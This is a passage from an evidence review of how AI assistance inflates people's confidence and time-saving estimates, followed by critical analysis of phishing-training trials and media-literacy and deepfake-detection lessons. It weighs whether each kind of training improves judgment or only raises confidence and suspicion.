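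Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that an available answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. Paid participants won ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one, so answering made sense whenever the chance of being right was above 50%. Those with the AI rated their confidence at 73.5 on average, so by their own estimate they were right to answer. A lower threshold may not be needed to explain why they answered, because they could have kept the same threshold as everyone else and been far too confident. At the rates in the table, a paid participant in Experiment 2 lost about 38 cents over the six questions with the AI and 8 cents without it. To find out whether the threshold also fell, researchers could compare how often people with and without AI answer when they are equally confident.

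### Better scores and inflated estimates

People can also overestimate themselves when AI helps them. *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 246 people worked on 20 logic problems from the U.S. law school admission test and had to send ChatGPT at least one prompt about each. They solved about 13 on average, three more than an earlier sample of people who worked without AI, but they overestimated their scores by four. The researchers found the same pattern in a second experiment with 452 people, which included its own group without AI, even though they rewarded participants for assessing themselves accurately.

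Some of those four points might have been there without ChatGPT, because the problems come from research on the Dunning-Kruger effect, where low scorers overestimate themselves even without help. Fernandes and colleagues no longer found that effect when people used ChatGPT.

Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that most participants rarely sent more than one prompt per problem, and often copied in the question and accepted the answer. The screen had a button for copying each problem, which made copying easy.

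Fernandes and colleagues also found that participants who rated their own AI literacy higher were more confident but judged their scores less accurately. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, concludes that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". But participants filled in the literacy questionnaire after they had solved the problems, and in the studies that compared self-ratings like these with tested knowledge of AI, the two had almost no relationship. People who rate themselves generously on a questionnaire may well do the same when they estimate their score, and that alone could produce the result. The finding gives little reason to think that teaching people about AI makes them overconfident.

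### Confidence before and after advice

It is less clear whether AI advice makes people more confident in their own abilities. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) had people plan events such as a camping trip or a dinner party. Before and after each plan, participants rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were in themselves and in the AI's information.

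In Colombatto and colleagues' first experiment, 200 people chose whether to see the AI's advice. Those who asked for it became more confident in the AI, and those who declined it became more confident in themselves. This difference might reflect the kind of person who declines help, so in the second experiment the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to get advice or not. Advice again raised confidence in the AI, but this time the people who received it also gained more confidence in themselves than those who didn't.

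The evidence for that second result is thin. Average self-confidence after the task was the same with and without advice, but it followed people's ratings from before the task less closely among those who got advice (a slope of 0.68, compared with 0.79 for those who didn't). If the averages are equal, a flatter slope means that advice raised the ratings of people who started out unsure and lowered those of people who started out confident. For someone one standard deviation from the average, the change was only about a tenth of a standard deviation. The difference in slopes barely reached statistical significance (p = .042). By then the researchers had enlarged the sample from 200 to 300 because the first results were inconclusive, as their preregistered plan allowed.

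Advice had clearer effects on the plans themselves. The researchers had secretly deleted three important steps from each piece of advice. People who received it wrote more complete plans overall, covering 56% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 44% for those without advice. But they had become more confident in the AI while including only 18% of the deleted steps, compared with 25% for those without advice.

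Marcoccia and colleagues asked how sure people were of an answer, while Colombatto and colleagues asked how good people thought they were at a task. AI help may therefore greatly raise confidence in a particular answer but hardly change confidence in a skill. Course evaluations usually ask about skills, so a little AI use may distort them less than the results from the film questions suggest. However, participants in the planning experiment got advice only twice, and using a chatbot every day might change how people see their own abilities.

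### Expected, felt and measured time savings

People also misjudge how much time AI saves them, which is easier to check. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied small tasks such as adding numbers, finding a spelling mistake or writing a thank-you note. One group predicted how long the tasks would take, and a largely separate group did them, either alone or with a chatbot. People expected the chatbot to save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5 seconds.

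| | Alone | With chatbot | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Measured | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People estimated fairly accurately how long the tasks would take them alone, but with the chatbot the tasks took twice as long as they had expected. They spent more time writing prompts than dealing with the answers. On the easiest tasks, the chatbot made people ten seconds slower.

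People also underestimated how often they would use the chatbot. In another experiment, participants said they would use it for 33% of the tasks, while those who could actually choose used it for 47%. Experience didn't correct the misjudgment. After doing two tasks with the chatbot, people chose it for 44.5% of later easy tasks, compared with 27.7% among those who had done the first two alone. They were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. Yu and colleagues measured this only minutes later, so the effect might be a short-lived habit.

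People can misjudge how much AI helped them even on work they have just finished. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 16 experienced developers, run by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models. METR randomly decided for each of 246 real tasks whether the developers could use AI. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI.

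The measured times were also self-reports, since the developers recorded how long they spent on each task. So their general impression at the end contradicted their own records. This fits the finding that people judge specific results better than broad abilities, and suggests that evaluators who have to rely on self-reports should ask about one task at a time.

The slowdown is out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI and 47 new ones took 4% less, although both results were compatible with no effect. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, think these figures understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. The researchers thought AI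 was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year before.

It is less clear whether people still overestimate the benefit. The median respondent in METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers reported working three times as fast with AI. METR knew of no study besides its 2025 trial that had compared the same people's perceived and measured gains. Its own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the trial. If so, knowing about the trial changed their self-reports without changing how much AI helped them.

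Comparisons with unaided work are also becoming harder to run. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot from November in which everyone used AI and the researchers randomly varied the model. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Because everyone used AI, the pilot shows how much better one model is than the other, but not whether people overestimate how much AI adds to their own work.

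### Why confidence might rise

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that fluency is part of the explanation, because an answer in smooth, assured prose feels like knowledge and so people stop asking themselves whether they know. They did not test this. All of their participants with AI saw fluent answers, so the effect could also come from trust in AI or from having an answer available. A direct test would be to give some people the same wrong answers in clumsy, hesitant prose.

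Another possibility is that people mistake the AI's knowledge for their own. Earlier research found that searching the internet leads people to overrate how well they can explain things. If AI advice had the same effect, people should stay more confident when they no longer have it. Colombatto and colleagues tested this by having everyone plan a final event without advice. Those who had received advice earlier were no more confident than the rest. This is some evidence against the idea, but the final event was different from the earlier ones, so people may not have thought the earlier advice applied to it.

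The third candidate explanation is that people take the ease of working with AI as a sign that the work is going quickly or well. Yu and colleagues found that people assigned to use the chatbot reported less mental effort than those who worked alone (1.74 compared with 2.36 on a seven-point scale). *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) also reports lower effort with similar completion times, among 1,237 people, but the two studies are so similar that they may not be independent evidence. Neither study tested whether lower effort causes higher confidence. In Yu and colleagues' last experiment, using the chatbot changed people's beliefs about how much time it saves but not about how much effort it saves, which makes effort a less obvious explanation for the time illusion.

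People's higher confidence may also be reasonable rather than biased. If a chatbot is usually right, its answer is a good reason to be more confident, and that confidence is misplaced only when people can't tell that an answer is wrong. To test this, researchers would need to show people a mix of right and wrong AI answers and see whether confidence rises more for the right ones.

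## What does phishing training change, and what does it leave people believing?

Employers were testing how people react to planted falsehoods in email long before anyone did so with chatbots. A phishing email poses as a message from a trusted sender to get the reader to click a link, open a file or enter a password. Many employers send their staff harmless imitations, called simulated phishing, and record who clicks. Many also require an annual awareness course, usually a set of videos and quizzes about online threats. In embedded training, anyone who clicks the link in a simulated phishing email lands on a page that explains the trick and how to spot the next one.

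These programs record what thousands of people do on ordinary working days, when they don't know that a particular message is a test. Studies of AI users rarely have such a record.

### A trial with nearly 20,000 hospital employees

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, studied both the annual course and embedded training at UC San Diego Health, a large medical center. In eight months of 2023, the center sent each of 19,789 employees one fake phishing email a month, using ten different emails. It randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups for the whole study. Employees who clicked saw an ordinary error page if they were in the control group, or a lesson if they were in one of the other four. The lesson was either a page of text or an interactive series of questions, and it covered either phishing in general or the email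 they had just clicked on.

Everyone had to take the annual course, so Ho and colleagues couldn't compare people with and without it. They instead compared people by how long ago they had taken it, and found no sign that those who had taken it recently clicked less. The odds of clicking were multiplied by 0.998 for every 30 days since the course (95% interval 0.996 to 1.000), so if anything people clicked slightly less as time passed. A benefit that wears off over the year is therefore very unlikely. A benefit that never faded would produce the same result, but Ho and colleagues cite earlier research in which gains on security tests had disappeared after one to five months.

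Embedded training reduced clicking only slightly. Averaged over the ten emails, people in the lesson groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than people in the control group. The table shows seven of the emails.

| Subject of the fake email | Clicked, control group | Clicked, average of the four lesson groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
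| Document to sign | 11.1% | 10.0% |
| Building evacuation plan | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| New dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| New vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

Whether employees clicked depended far more on the phishing email's topic than on whether they had been offered training. Nearly a third clicked on the email about their vacation, with or without training, while hardly any clicked on the one about a password reset.

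The effect on a person who has seen a lesson may be larger than 1.7 points. Only people who click get a lesson, and about 10% of employees had clicked by the end of the first month and 56% by the end of the eighth. For most of the study, most people in the lesson groups hadn't seen one. If 30% had seen one by the time of a typical later test, and the lessons affected nobody else, those 30% would have to click nearly six points less often to produce an overall difference of 1.7 points. This is a rough estimate, and the 1.7-point figure is the relevant one for an employer because it describes the whole workforce.

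### Who finishes the lesson

Over half of the visits to the lessons ended within ten seconds, and people pressed the button to mark a lesson complete in only 24% of cases. They finished repeat lessons as often as first ones, so they probably weren't skipping lessons because they were tired of them.

People who had completed at least one interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later fake email than people who had opened such lessons but never finished one. The lessons may have helped. But careful people may also be more likely both to finish lessons and to look closely at their email, in which case they would have clicked less anyway.

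Ho and colleagues acknowledge this problem but see some evidence of real learning. They argue that if carefulness were the whole explanation, people who finished a page of text should also have done better than those who didn't, but they did no better. However, a reader could finish the text by scrolling down to the button, while the interactive version required an answer to every question, so finishing the interactive version may be a better sign of a careful person.

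Comparing the randomly assigned groups is fairer, and it shows almost no difference between the two formats. Averaged over the ten emails, 12.0% of people in the interactive groups clicked, compared with 12.1% in the text groups. So few people finished the lessons that even a real benefit of finishing would hardly change these averages. An employer can't assume that requiring everyone to finish would cut clicks by 19%.

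### Why studies disagree

The research as a whole looks more favorable than the San Diego trial. *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024) pooled 69 studies of training against phishing and other online threats. Training improved knowledge, attitudes and other precursors of behavior by 1.02 standard deviations, a very large effect. The estimated improvement in behavior itself was only 0.36 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.80.

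Prümmer and colleagues conclude that current training shows a "clear inability" to change behavior. This conclusion is too strong, because the interval includes both no benefit and a large one. Their two categories also don't separate self-reports from behavior. Knowledge tests count as precursors, and some of the behavior studies relied on what participants said they did, according to Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog's *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs*. If people exaggerate their good habits after a course, the true effect on behavior is smaller than 0.36.

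Much of the disagreement between studies therefore comes from measuring different things. Someone who sorts emails into real and fake right after a lesson knows that some are fake and has no other task. At work, the same person is trying to get through an inbox and may click on an email that she would have recognized as fake in the classroom.

A study also needs an untrained group to show how much of a drop in clicks is due to training. The training company KnowBe4 compares click rates before training with rates 90 days and a year or more later, across 14.5 million users. *Research finds training can produce huge reductions in phishing success*, an article on these figures, puts the starting rate at 33.1%. But the comparison has no untrained group, so the drop could have other causes. If UC San Diego Health had sent everyone the vacation email first and the password email last, clicks would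 have fallen by 94% even if nobody had learned anything. Ho and colleagues make a similar objection to *Evaluating organizational phishing awareness training on an enterprise scale*, in which Hillman, Harel and Toch studied about 5,000 employees of an Israeli financial institution. Clicks fell over time there too, but the study had no true untrained group.

Even randomized trials have reached different results. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports a trial by ETH Zurich researchers in which a large company sent 14,733 employees eight fake phishing emails each over 15 months. Half of the employees saw a lesson page if they entered a password or enabled the hidden code in an attached file. That half made these mistakes with about 4.6% of the emails they received (2,730 times), compared with about 3.7% (2,155 times) in the half without lessons. The lesson seems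 to have made people more likely to fall for phishing.

Ho and colleagues suggest that the lesson's format may be part of the reason. The ETH lesson was a page of text, and in San Diego, people who completed several text lessons were more likely to click again. But only people who keep clicking can complete several lessons, and adjusting for earlier clicks may not fully correct for this. The San Diego groups that got text lessons also clicked less than the control group, so a text format alone can't explain why the lesson backfired in the ETH study.

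Lain, Jost and colleagues then ran a shorter trial (*Content, Nudges and Incentives*, 2024), sending 4,554 employees three fake emails in six weeks. Some employees who entered a password saw a lesson. Others got only an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that another mistake would mean compulsory training. The control group received no feedback. The table covers people who entered a password at least once.

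| Response to a mistake | People | Clicked in all three emails | Entered a password in all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 127 | 15.0% | 7.9% |
| Lesson | 151 | 12.6% | 0.7% |
| Warning email | 136 | 6.6% | 1.5% |

The lesson didn't significantly reduce clicks, but it did reduce password mistakes, although the difference in the last column is between ten people in the control group and one in the lesson group. The warning email prevented about as many password mistakes as the lesson did, and more clicks, even though it taught nothing about how to recognize phishing. Lain and colleagues conclude that embedded training works as a reminder and that its content adds little. But the warning email was also a threat, so the trial can't show whether a friendly reminder would have worked as well.

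If phishing training works mainly as a reminder, its benefit should shrink as the delay before the next test grows, because people forget. The trials partly fit this. Lain and colleagues found a benefit with emails at least two weeks apart, and Ho and colleagues found a small one with monthly emails. The 15-month trial sent an email about every two months and found no benefit. But forgetting can only reduce a benefit to zero, so it doesn't explain why people in that trial did worse with the lesson than without it.

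### Does the lesson make people feel safe?

The harm may have come from people misunderstanding the lesson page. After the 15-month trial, Lain and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 1,000 randomly chosen participants, and 151 completed it. Among those who remembered the page, 43% chose the statement that seeing it "made me feel safe", and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought that the company had just blocked a real attack and concluded that clicking was less dangerous than they had feared.

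The later trial gives some support to this idea. Lain and colleagues interviewed 25 employees, of whom 20 had failed at least two of the three tests. Some confused the tests with real attacks that the IT department had stopped, and some came away overconfident in their own ability or convinced that mistakes had no consequences. The interviews show that such misunderstandings occur, but not how common they are or whether they cause more clicks. The questionnaire was anonymous, so the researchers couldn't check whether the people who felt safe were the ones who clicked again.

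Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, propose a similar explanation for their results at a large U.S. research university. They analyzed 17 simulated phishing campaigns sent to 19,341 employees between 2016 and 2020. People who clicked on one fake email clicked on the next one 20% of the time, compared with 9% for people who hadn't clicked. Most of this gap arises because some people are always more likely to click. After adjusting for this, Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and seeing the lesson raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

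The effect was somewhat larger for people who spent at least 20 seconds on the lesson page (8.0 points) than for those who left within ten seconds or let the page time out (6.9 points). Hydari and colleagues suspect that a friendly page with no penalty emboldens people, but they had only the logs, which don't record how bold anyone felt. Everyone who clicked also got a lesson, so they couldn't separate the effect of the lesson from that of the click. People who linger on the page may also differ from people who leave it, just as those who finished lessons in San Diego may have differed from those who didn't.

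The design of the training page may matter. Persistent clicking nearly disappeared after pages that discussed the emotions or mental shortcuts behind the mistake and also urged people to report suspicious emails. However, each campaign used a different email and page, so the email may explain part of the page's apparent effect.

### How sure people are that they can spot phishing

Feeling able to spot a fake is different from feeling protected by an employer, and researchers have studied it mostly outside training. In *Better Beware* (2019), Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis asked people whether emails were phishing and how sure they were. On average, people's confidence matched their accuracy reasonably well, but it was only weakly related to which of their judgments were right. They were consistently overconfident when the email was phishing.

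Canfield and colleagues also found that people whose confidence better distinguished their right judgments from their wrong ones were less likely to have malicious files on their home computers. This suggests that confidence in individual judgments can be worth measuring. People who know when they are unsure can check the sender or ask a colleague.

In *Overconfidence in Phishing Email Detection*, Wang, Li and Rao (2016) had 600 people judge a mix of phishing emails and genuine business emails. Several kinds of confidence, including people's general belief in their ability to detect phishing, predicted their accuracy poorly. People were more overconfident when they knew the company the email claimed to come from, and less overconfident when they put more thought into the task. *SoK* (2022), a review of research on who falls for phishing, likewise concludes that people usually overestimate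 their ability to detect it.

In KnowBe4's *Security Approaches Around the Globe* (2025), 86% of employees surveyed said they could confidently identify phishing emails. Without a test, this figure can't show that they are overconfident. Most people ignore most phishing emails they get, so many of the 86% may be thinking of the obvious ones, and they would be right about those.

None of this shows whether training changes people's confidence, or whether any change is justified. Very few training trials have measured both confidence and behavior. In their two trials, Lain and colleagues asked people about their beliefs only at the end, and Ho and colleagues recorded clicks and time spent on lessons but not confidence.

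*The Effects of Group Discussion and Role-playing Training on Self-efficacy* (Chen, Sacré and colleagues, 2024) is one of the exceptions. Self-efficacy here means people's belief in their own ability to recognize suspicious emails and keep up with new tricks. The researchers assigned 105 employees of a European university to a group discussion about phishing, a role-play in which they wrote phishing emails themselves, or a control group. They measured self-efficacy three times and sent everyone three fake emails.

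Self-efficacy rose after both kinds of training, and trained participants reported more of the fake emails than the control group did. The evidence on reporting is stronger because it comes from a comparison with untrained people, while the rise in self-efficacy comes only from comparing each group with its own earlier ratings. These averages also don't show whether the people who gained the most confidence became the best at reporting.

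Training can also improve performance without raising confidence much. *Experiencer, Helper, or Observer* (2026) describes a simulation in which older adults learned to recognize online fraud by playing the victim, helping the victim or watching. Those who played the victim or the helper identified signs of fraud better than a control group (p = .002 and p < .001). They were also slightly more confident that they could recognize fraud, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = .58).

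In *A Study of Different Awareness Campaigns in a Company* (2023), employees in trained groups were two to three times as likely to report a fake email as those in the baseline group. In a survey, employees rated their technical knowledge only slightly higher than before. The survey was small and some respondents had received no training, so it can't show how confidence changed in the people whose reporting improved.

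These studies show that confidence can rise a lot, a little or not at all while performance improves. They do not support a general claim that phishing training makes people overconfident. Ho and colleagues mention earlier research in which phishing simulations lowered people's belief in their own abilities, which is plausible, since people learn about their mistakes from a simulation.

### What click rates leave out

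Click rates measure behavior, but they don't directly measure whether people can detect phishing, partly because they depend on the email. *Different Seas Different Phishes* (2025), which covered 36 organizations, found that results also vary a good deal between industries. So a company with a click rate of 5% doesn't necessarily have a more careful workforce than one with 15%, since the emails it sent may just have been easier to recognize as phishing.

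Not clicking can also have many explanations. In the campaigns that Hydari and colleagues studied, people clicked on 12.5% of the fake emails, reported 5.6%, and did neither with more than four in five. Of the emails tracked for opening, only 35% were recorded as opened. Such tracking may miss some openings, but many of the people who "passed" probably never read the message. Lain and colleagues also argue in their 2024 study that only a report proves someone noticed the fake.

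A click doesn't always mean someone fell for the trick. Some people open a link to inspect the website before deciding whether to trust it. In the 15-month trial, 73% of clicks led to a dangerous action such as entering a password, but the company didn't check the passwords, so some may have been made up. Ho and colleagues also had to remove clicks by Microsoft's automatic link checker from their data.

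A phishing lesson can look like a failure if an evaluator counts only clicks, but a modest success if they count only reports. According to Hydari and colleagues, people who had clicked and seen the lesson were up to 7.1 percentage points more likely to click next time, but also 0.8 points more likely to report the next email. Clicks and reports may both have risen because fewer people ignored the email.

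Reports of phishing emails are useful to an employer even if many people click. In the 15-month trial, about 10% of the reports of a fake email came within five minutes of its arrival and 30% to 40% within half an hour, early enough to warn others or delete the remaining copies. CERIAS's *2026 Annual Security Symposium* (2026) includes a study in which people who did an interactive phishing exercise on top of a lecture reported 37% more often than an untrained group, though the researchers call the effect modest.

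But people also report legitimate emails, and simulated phishing doesn't measure these false alarms because every email in the test is fake. Someone who reported every email in her inbox would get a perfect score, much as Dana did well when the answers were wrong after the suspicion lesson.

Lain and colleagues also looked at real emails and put the average accuracy of reports in the 15-month trial at 68%, but that figure appears to include reports of the company's own fake phishing emails. Of the 7,191 other emails that people reported, 49% were harmless, 33% were spam or unwanted newsletters, and only about 18% were malicious. The false alarms made little work for the company, since software sorted out most of them and left about 1.5 emails a day for the IT department. The figures don't include the consequences for employees who ignored a genuine request because it looked suspicious.

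The same gap affects another intervention from that trial. A short warning above the email cut clicks by 64%, far more than any lesson did. But the company put these warnings only on its fake emails, so employees who noticed this could treat every warning as proof that the email was fake. In real use, some warnings would appear on genuine emails, and people might start to ignore the warnings.

### The case for keeping the training

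Defenders of training argue that filters will always miss some attacks. UC San Diego Health receives about 30 million emails a month, according to HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025), and its gateway blocks half of them. Even if 99.9% of the rest were harmless or caught, about 15,000 potentially malicious emails would still reach employees each month, so it matters whether employees can recognize them.

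The training company Hoxhunt argues that poor results reflect poor training. In *The Wall Street Journal got it wrong*, it recommends examples that resemble people's actual work, such as fake invoices for the finance department, and simulations that adapt to each person's skill. People who click get easier emails next time "to rebuild self-efficacy", and people who report them get harder ones. This may be good teaching, but it makes click rates nearly useless as evidence of learning, because a person who gets an easier email after every mistake will probably click less even if she has learned nothing. To find out whether such a program works, Hoxhunt's customers would need to occasionally send the same emails to trained and untrained employees.

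It-daily reports that the San Diego researchers see their results as a reason to improve training rather than abandon it, and that they think companies should demand proof from the firms that sell it. In their paper, Ho and colleagues are more pessimistic about existing programs and conclude that an organization with limited money would probably do better to spend it on technical protection.

The value of a 1.7-point reduction depends on the attack. If the harm grows with every click, lowering the average click rate from just under 14% to 12% prevents about an eighth of the harm, which could justify a cheap program. But if an attacker needs only one victim and writes to 20 employees who decide independently, the chance that at least one clicks falls only from 95% to 92%. A password manager that fills in passwords only on the genuine website can protect people in such an attack even when they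 are certain that the fake site is real.

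## Do media-literacy and deepfake lessons improve judgment or only confidence?

Schools, governments and social media companies try to teach people to judge the news for themselves, because no software protects people from false news as reliably as a password manager protects a password. Media-literacy lessons explain, for example, how to check a source or recognize manipulative language. Newer lessons cover deepfakes, which are AI-made images, videos or recordings that look or sound real.

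Researchers who study these lessons can show people true items as well as false ones, unlike in simulated phishing. This lets them tell whether a lesson improved people's judgment or only made them more suspicious in general. But they rarely see what people do afterwards in ordinary life.

### Overconfidence before any lesson

Most people think they are good at recognizing false news. In *Overconfidence in news judgments is associated with false news susceptibility*, Lyons, Montgomery and colleagues (2021) surveyed two national samples of Americans around the 2018 midterm elections. Participants rated the accuracy of twelve headlines, eight from mainstream outlets and four that fact-checkers had found false. The researchers measured discernment by subtracting each person's average rating of the false headlines from their average rating of the mainstream ones. Participants also estimated how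 they ranked against other Americans, from 1 (the bottom) to 100 (the top).

About 90% of participants rated themselves above average, and they overrated their rank by an average of 22 percentiles. Their self-ratings were only weakly correlated with their skill (r = .08 in one sample and .10 in the other). The lowest-scoring quarter put themselves at about the 63rd percentile, and the highest-scoring quarter at about the 74th. Lyons and colleagues interpret this as a Dunning-Kruger effect, but regression to the mean would produce much the same pattern, so the average overrating of 22 percentiles is better evidence of overconfidence.

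The researchers also had records of the websites that 2,547 of the participants visited. In the larger sample, 6.5% visited at least one false-news site after the survey. People at the 95th percentile of overconfidence were about six percentage points more likely to do so than people at the 5th, after adjustment for demographics and the political slant of their news. They were no more likely to visit mainstream news sites, so they weren't just reading more news. The smaller sample showed no significant link.

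These results are hard to interpret because Lyons and colleagues define overconfidence as self-rated rank minus actual rank. People can score high either by rating themselves highly or by being bad at the task, and people who can't recognize false news in a survey would be expected to visit more of it. When the researchers separated the two components, only actual skill significantly predicted visits. But they point out that the two estimates were similar in size and that self-rated rank was probably measured less precisely, since it came from two questions and skill came from twelve headlines. Another method, which removes the part of people's self-ratings that their skill can explain, did show a link in the combined samples. So there is some evidence, though weak, that an inflated self-image matters in addition to a lack of skill.

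The link also doesn't show that overconfidence leads people to false news. Lyons and colleagues note that reading false news could instead cause overconfidence. People who often read false stories may find such claims familiar, mistake familiarity for truth, and misjudge how well they detect falsehoods. To test whether overconfidence is a cause, researchers could tell a random half of participants how well they did and compare what the two halves read.

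Overconfidence may also keep people from taking lessons. In *Inoculation hesitancy* (Johnson and Madsen, 2024), participants thought that they were better than the average person at detecting misinformation and that other people would benefit more from a lesson. A voluntary course may therefore miss some of the people who need it most.

### What the average improvement measures

Media-literacy lessons change how people rate the news. A meta-analysis of 33 studies with 36,256 participants found that the lessons improved assessments of fake news by 0.53 standard deviations (95% interval 0.29 to 0.78). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who had a lesson did better than about 70% of people who didn't. Another meta-analysis, *Media Literacy Interventions Improve Resilience to Misinformation*, covered 49 experiments with 81,155 participants and also found an overall benefit.

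In a typical study, participants rate how accurate or credible headlines are. Like sorting emails in a phishing class, this only measures how well people judge when asked. On social media, where nobody prompts them to judge, people may share a story without considering whether it is true.

A lesson can also lower belief in fake news by making people doubt all news, as Dana's suspicion lesson did, so a study has to measure belief in true headlines too.

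### Better judgment or more doubt

Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested belief in true and false claims among 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Some participants saw Facebook posts with tips on spotting fake news, others saw tips on spotting biased news, and others saw fact-checks or news stories about misinformation. Everyone then rated three true and two false statements on a four-point scale.

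The title describes the interventions as a whole, but it fits the literacy tips less well:

| Tips | Country | Belief in false statements | Belief in true statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake news | United States | Fell by 0.14 points | No significant change |
| Spotting fake news | Poland | No significant change | No significant change |
| Spotting biased news | United States | No significant change | Fell by 0.10 points |
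| Spotting biased news | Poland | No significant change | Fell by 0.16 points |

None of the interventions had a significant effect in Hong Kong. Neither kind of tip significantly improved discernment in the United States or Poland, though with only five statements per person, the study could easily have missed a small improvement. When Hoes and colleagues surveyed the US participants again a week later, all the effects had disappeared.

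Hoes and colleagues argue that even a small loss of belief in true news can do more harm than good, because most people see far more reliable news than false news.

Other lessons have also made people doubt accurate news. *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism* reports that a health-focused lesson made U.S. adults more suspicious of accurate cancer news. *The Potential for Media Literacy to Combat Misinformation* (Anstead, Edwards and colleagues, 2025), a review of research up to 2021, describes a Ukrainian experiment with 412 people. Those who took the training were more skeptical of both true and false news for up to a year.

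### The argument over a fake-news game

Researchers have argued about this most over *Bad News*, an online game in which players build a fake-news empire and learn six manipulation techniques. Its designers call this approach inoculation because it exposes players to weakened examples of misinformation, as a vaccine exposes the body to a weakened virus.

*Good News about Bad News* describes a trial in which about 200 people played either *Bad News* or *Tetris* for 15 minutes. Before and after the game, they rated the reliability of 18 fake Twitter posts from 1 to 7, along with their confidence in each rating. The average reliability rating fell by 0.45 points among *Bad News* players and by 0.09 among *Tetris* players. Confidence rose by 0.22 points among *Bad News* players and fell by 0.06 among *Tetris* players.

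The trial's designers were also reassured that confidence rose significantly, relative to the *Tetris* players, only among people who came to trust the fake posts less (by 0.31 points), and not among the rest (by 0.14 points). But the second group was small, and the difference between 0.31 and 0.14 could easily be due to chance, so the trial doesn't establish that the game raised confidence only in people who improved. Someone who came to doubt everything would also have counted as improved.

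Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalyzed earlier studies and found no gain in discernment. They concluded that games like this one mainly make people answer "false" more often, for both true and fake news. *Re-examining the bad news game* reports that, in the trial with *Tetris*, players' tendency to call posts false grew by 0.47 standard deviations, while their discernment improved by only 0.09, which could be due to chance. In the same trial, players' confidence rose by about half a standard deviation more than the control group's.

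The trial does not establish that the lesson raised confidence without raising skill. It included only three true posts, too few to measure discernment well. The confidence figures also cover only the fake posts. Players had rightly become more doubtful of these, so their extra confidence was justified, but it might not have been for true posts.

Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023), in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, repeated the trial with 353 students and more true posts than the original, using eight true posts and 24 false ones. Among students who played *Bad News*, belief in the false posts fell by 0.58 standard deviations and belief in the true ones by 0.51. Their discernment did not improve. The replication dropped the confidence ratings, so we don't know whether these students also became more confident.

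The game's designers and their colleagues have made two main replies. *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (Leder, Schellinger et al.) found that players' discernment improves if the game includes exercises that tell them whether their judgments are right. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori et al., 2025) reanalyzed 33 inoculation experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved discernment without making people more suspicious in general. Stafford notes in *Helping people spot misinformation* that the critics' reanalysis covered only eight studies.

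The larger analysis is good evidence that inoculation sometimes improves discernment. But it averages results across different games and videos, so it doesn't show that *Bad News* itself helps people judge ordinary headlines. *Re-examining the bad news game* tested this with Indian headlines and found no improvement in discernment, although an earlier study with the same design had found one.

The type of test may explain part of the disagreement. Experiments on inoculation videos have often tested people on posts written by the researchers, which either use the technique from the lesson or are neutral. Recognizing emotional language in such a post is different from knowing whether a news story is true, since true stories can also use emotional language and false ones can do without it.

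### Lessons on AI-made images

Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, compared five short lessons on AI-made images. They recruited 1,200 Americans and randomly assigned them to one of the lessons or to a control group:

- The text lesson described common errors, such as merged fingers or impossible shadows.
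- The visual lesson added an example image for each error.
- The game had people find the errors against the clock.
- The feedback lesson had people judge ten images and told them after each one whether they were right.
- The knowledge lesson explained how AI generates images.

Participants then judged ten fake and five real images. Afterwards, they rated their confidence in telling real from fake on a scale from 0 to 100. The table's column for all images averages the two accuracy figures, weighted by the number of images of each kind.

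| Lesson | Fake images recognized | Real images recognized | All images | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 84.0% | 68.9% | 68.0 |
| Text | 68.8% | 83.0% | 73.5% | 72.8 |
| Visual | 74.3% | 80.0% | 76.2% | 72.4 |
| Game | 65.7% | 81.4% | 70.9% | 68.2 |
| Feedback | 60.0% | 84.3% | 68.1% | 74.2 |
| Knowledge | 64.5% | 84.0% | 71.0% | 67.8 |

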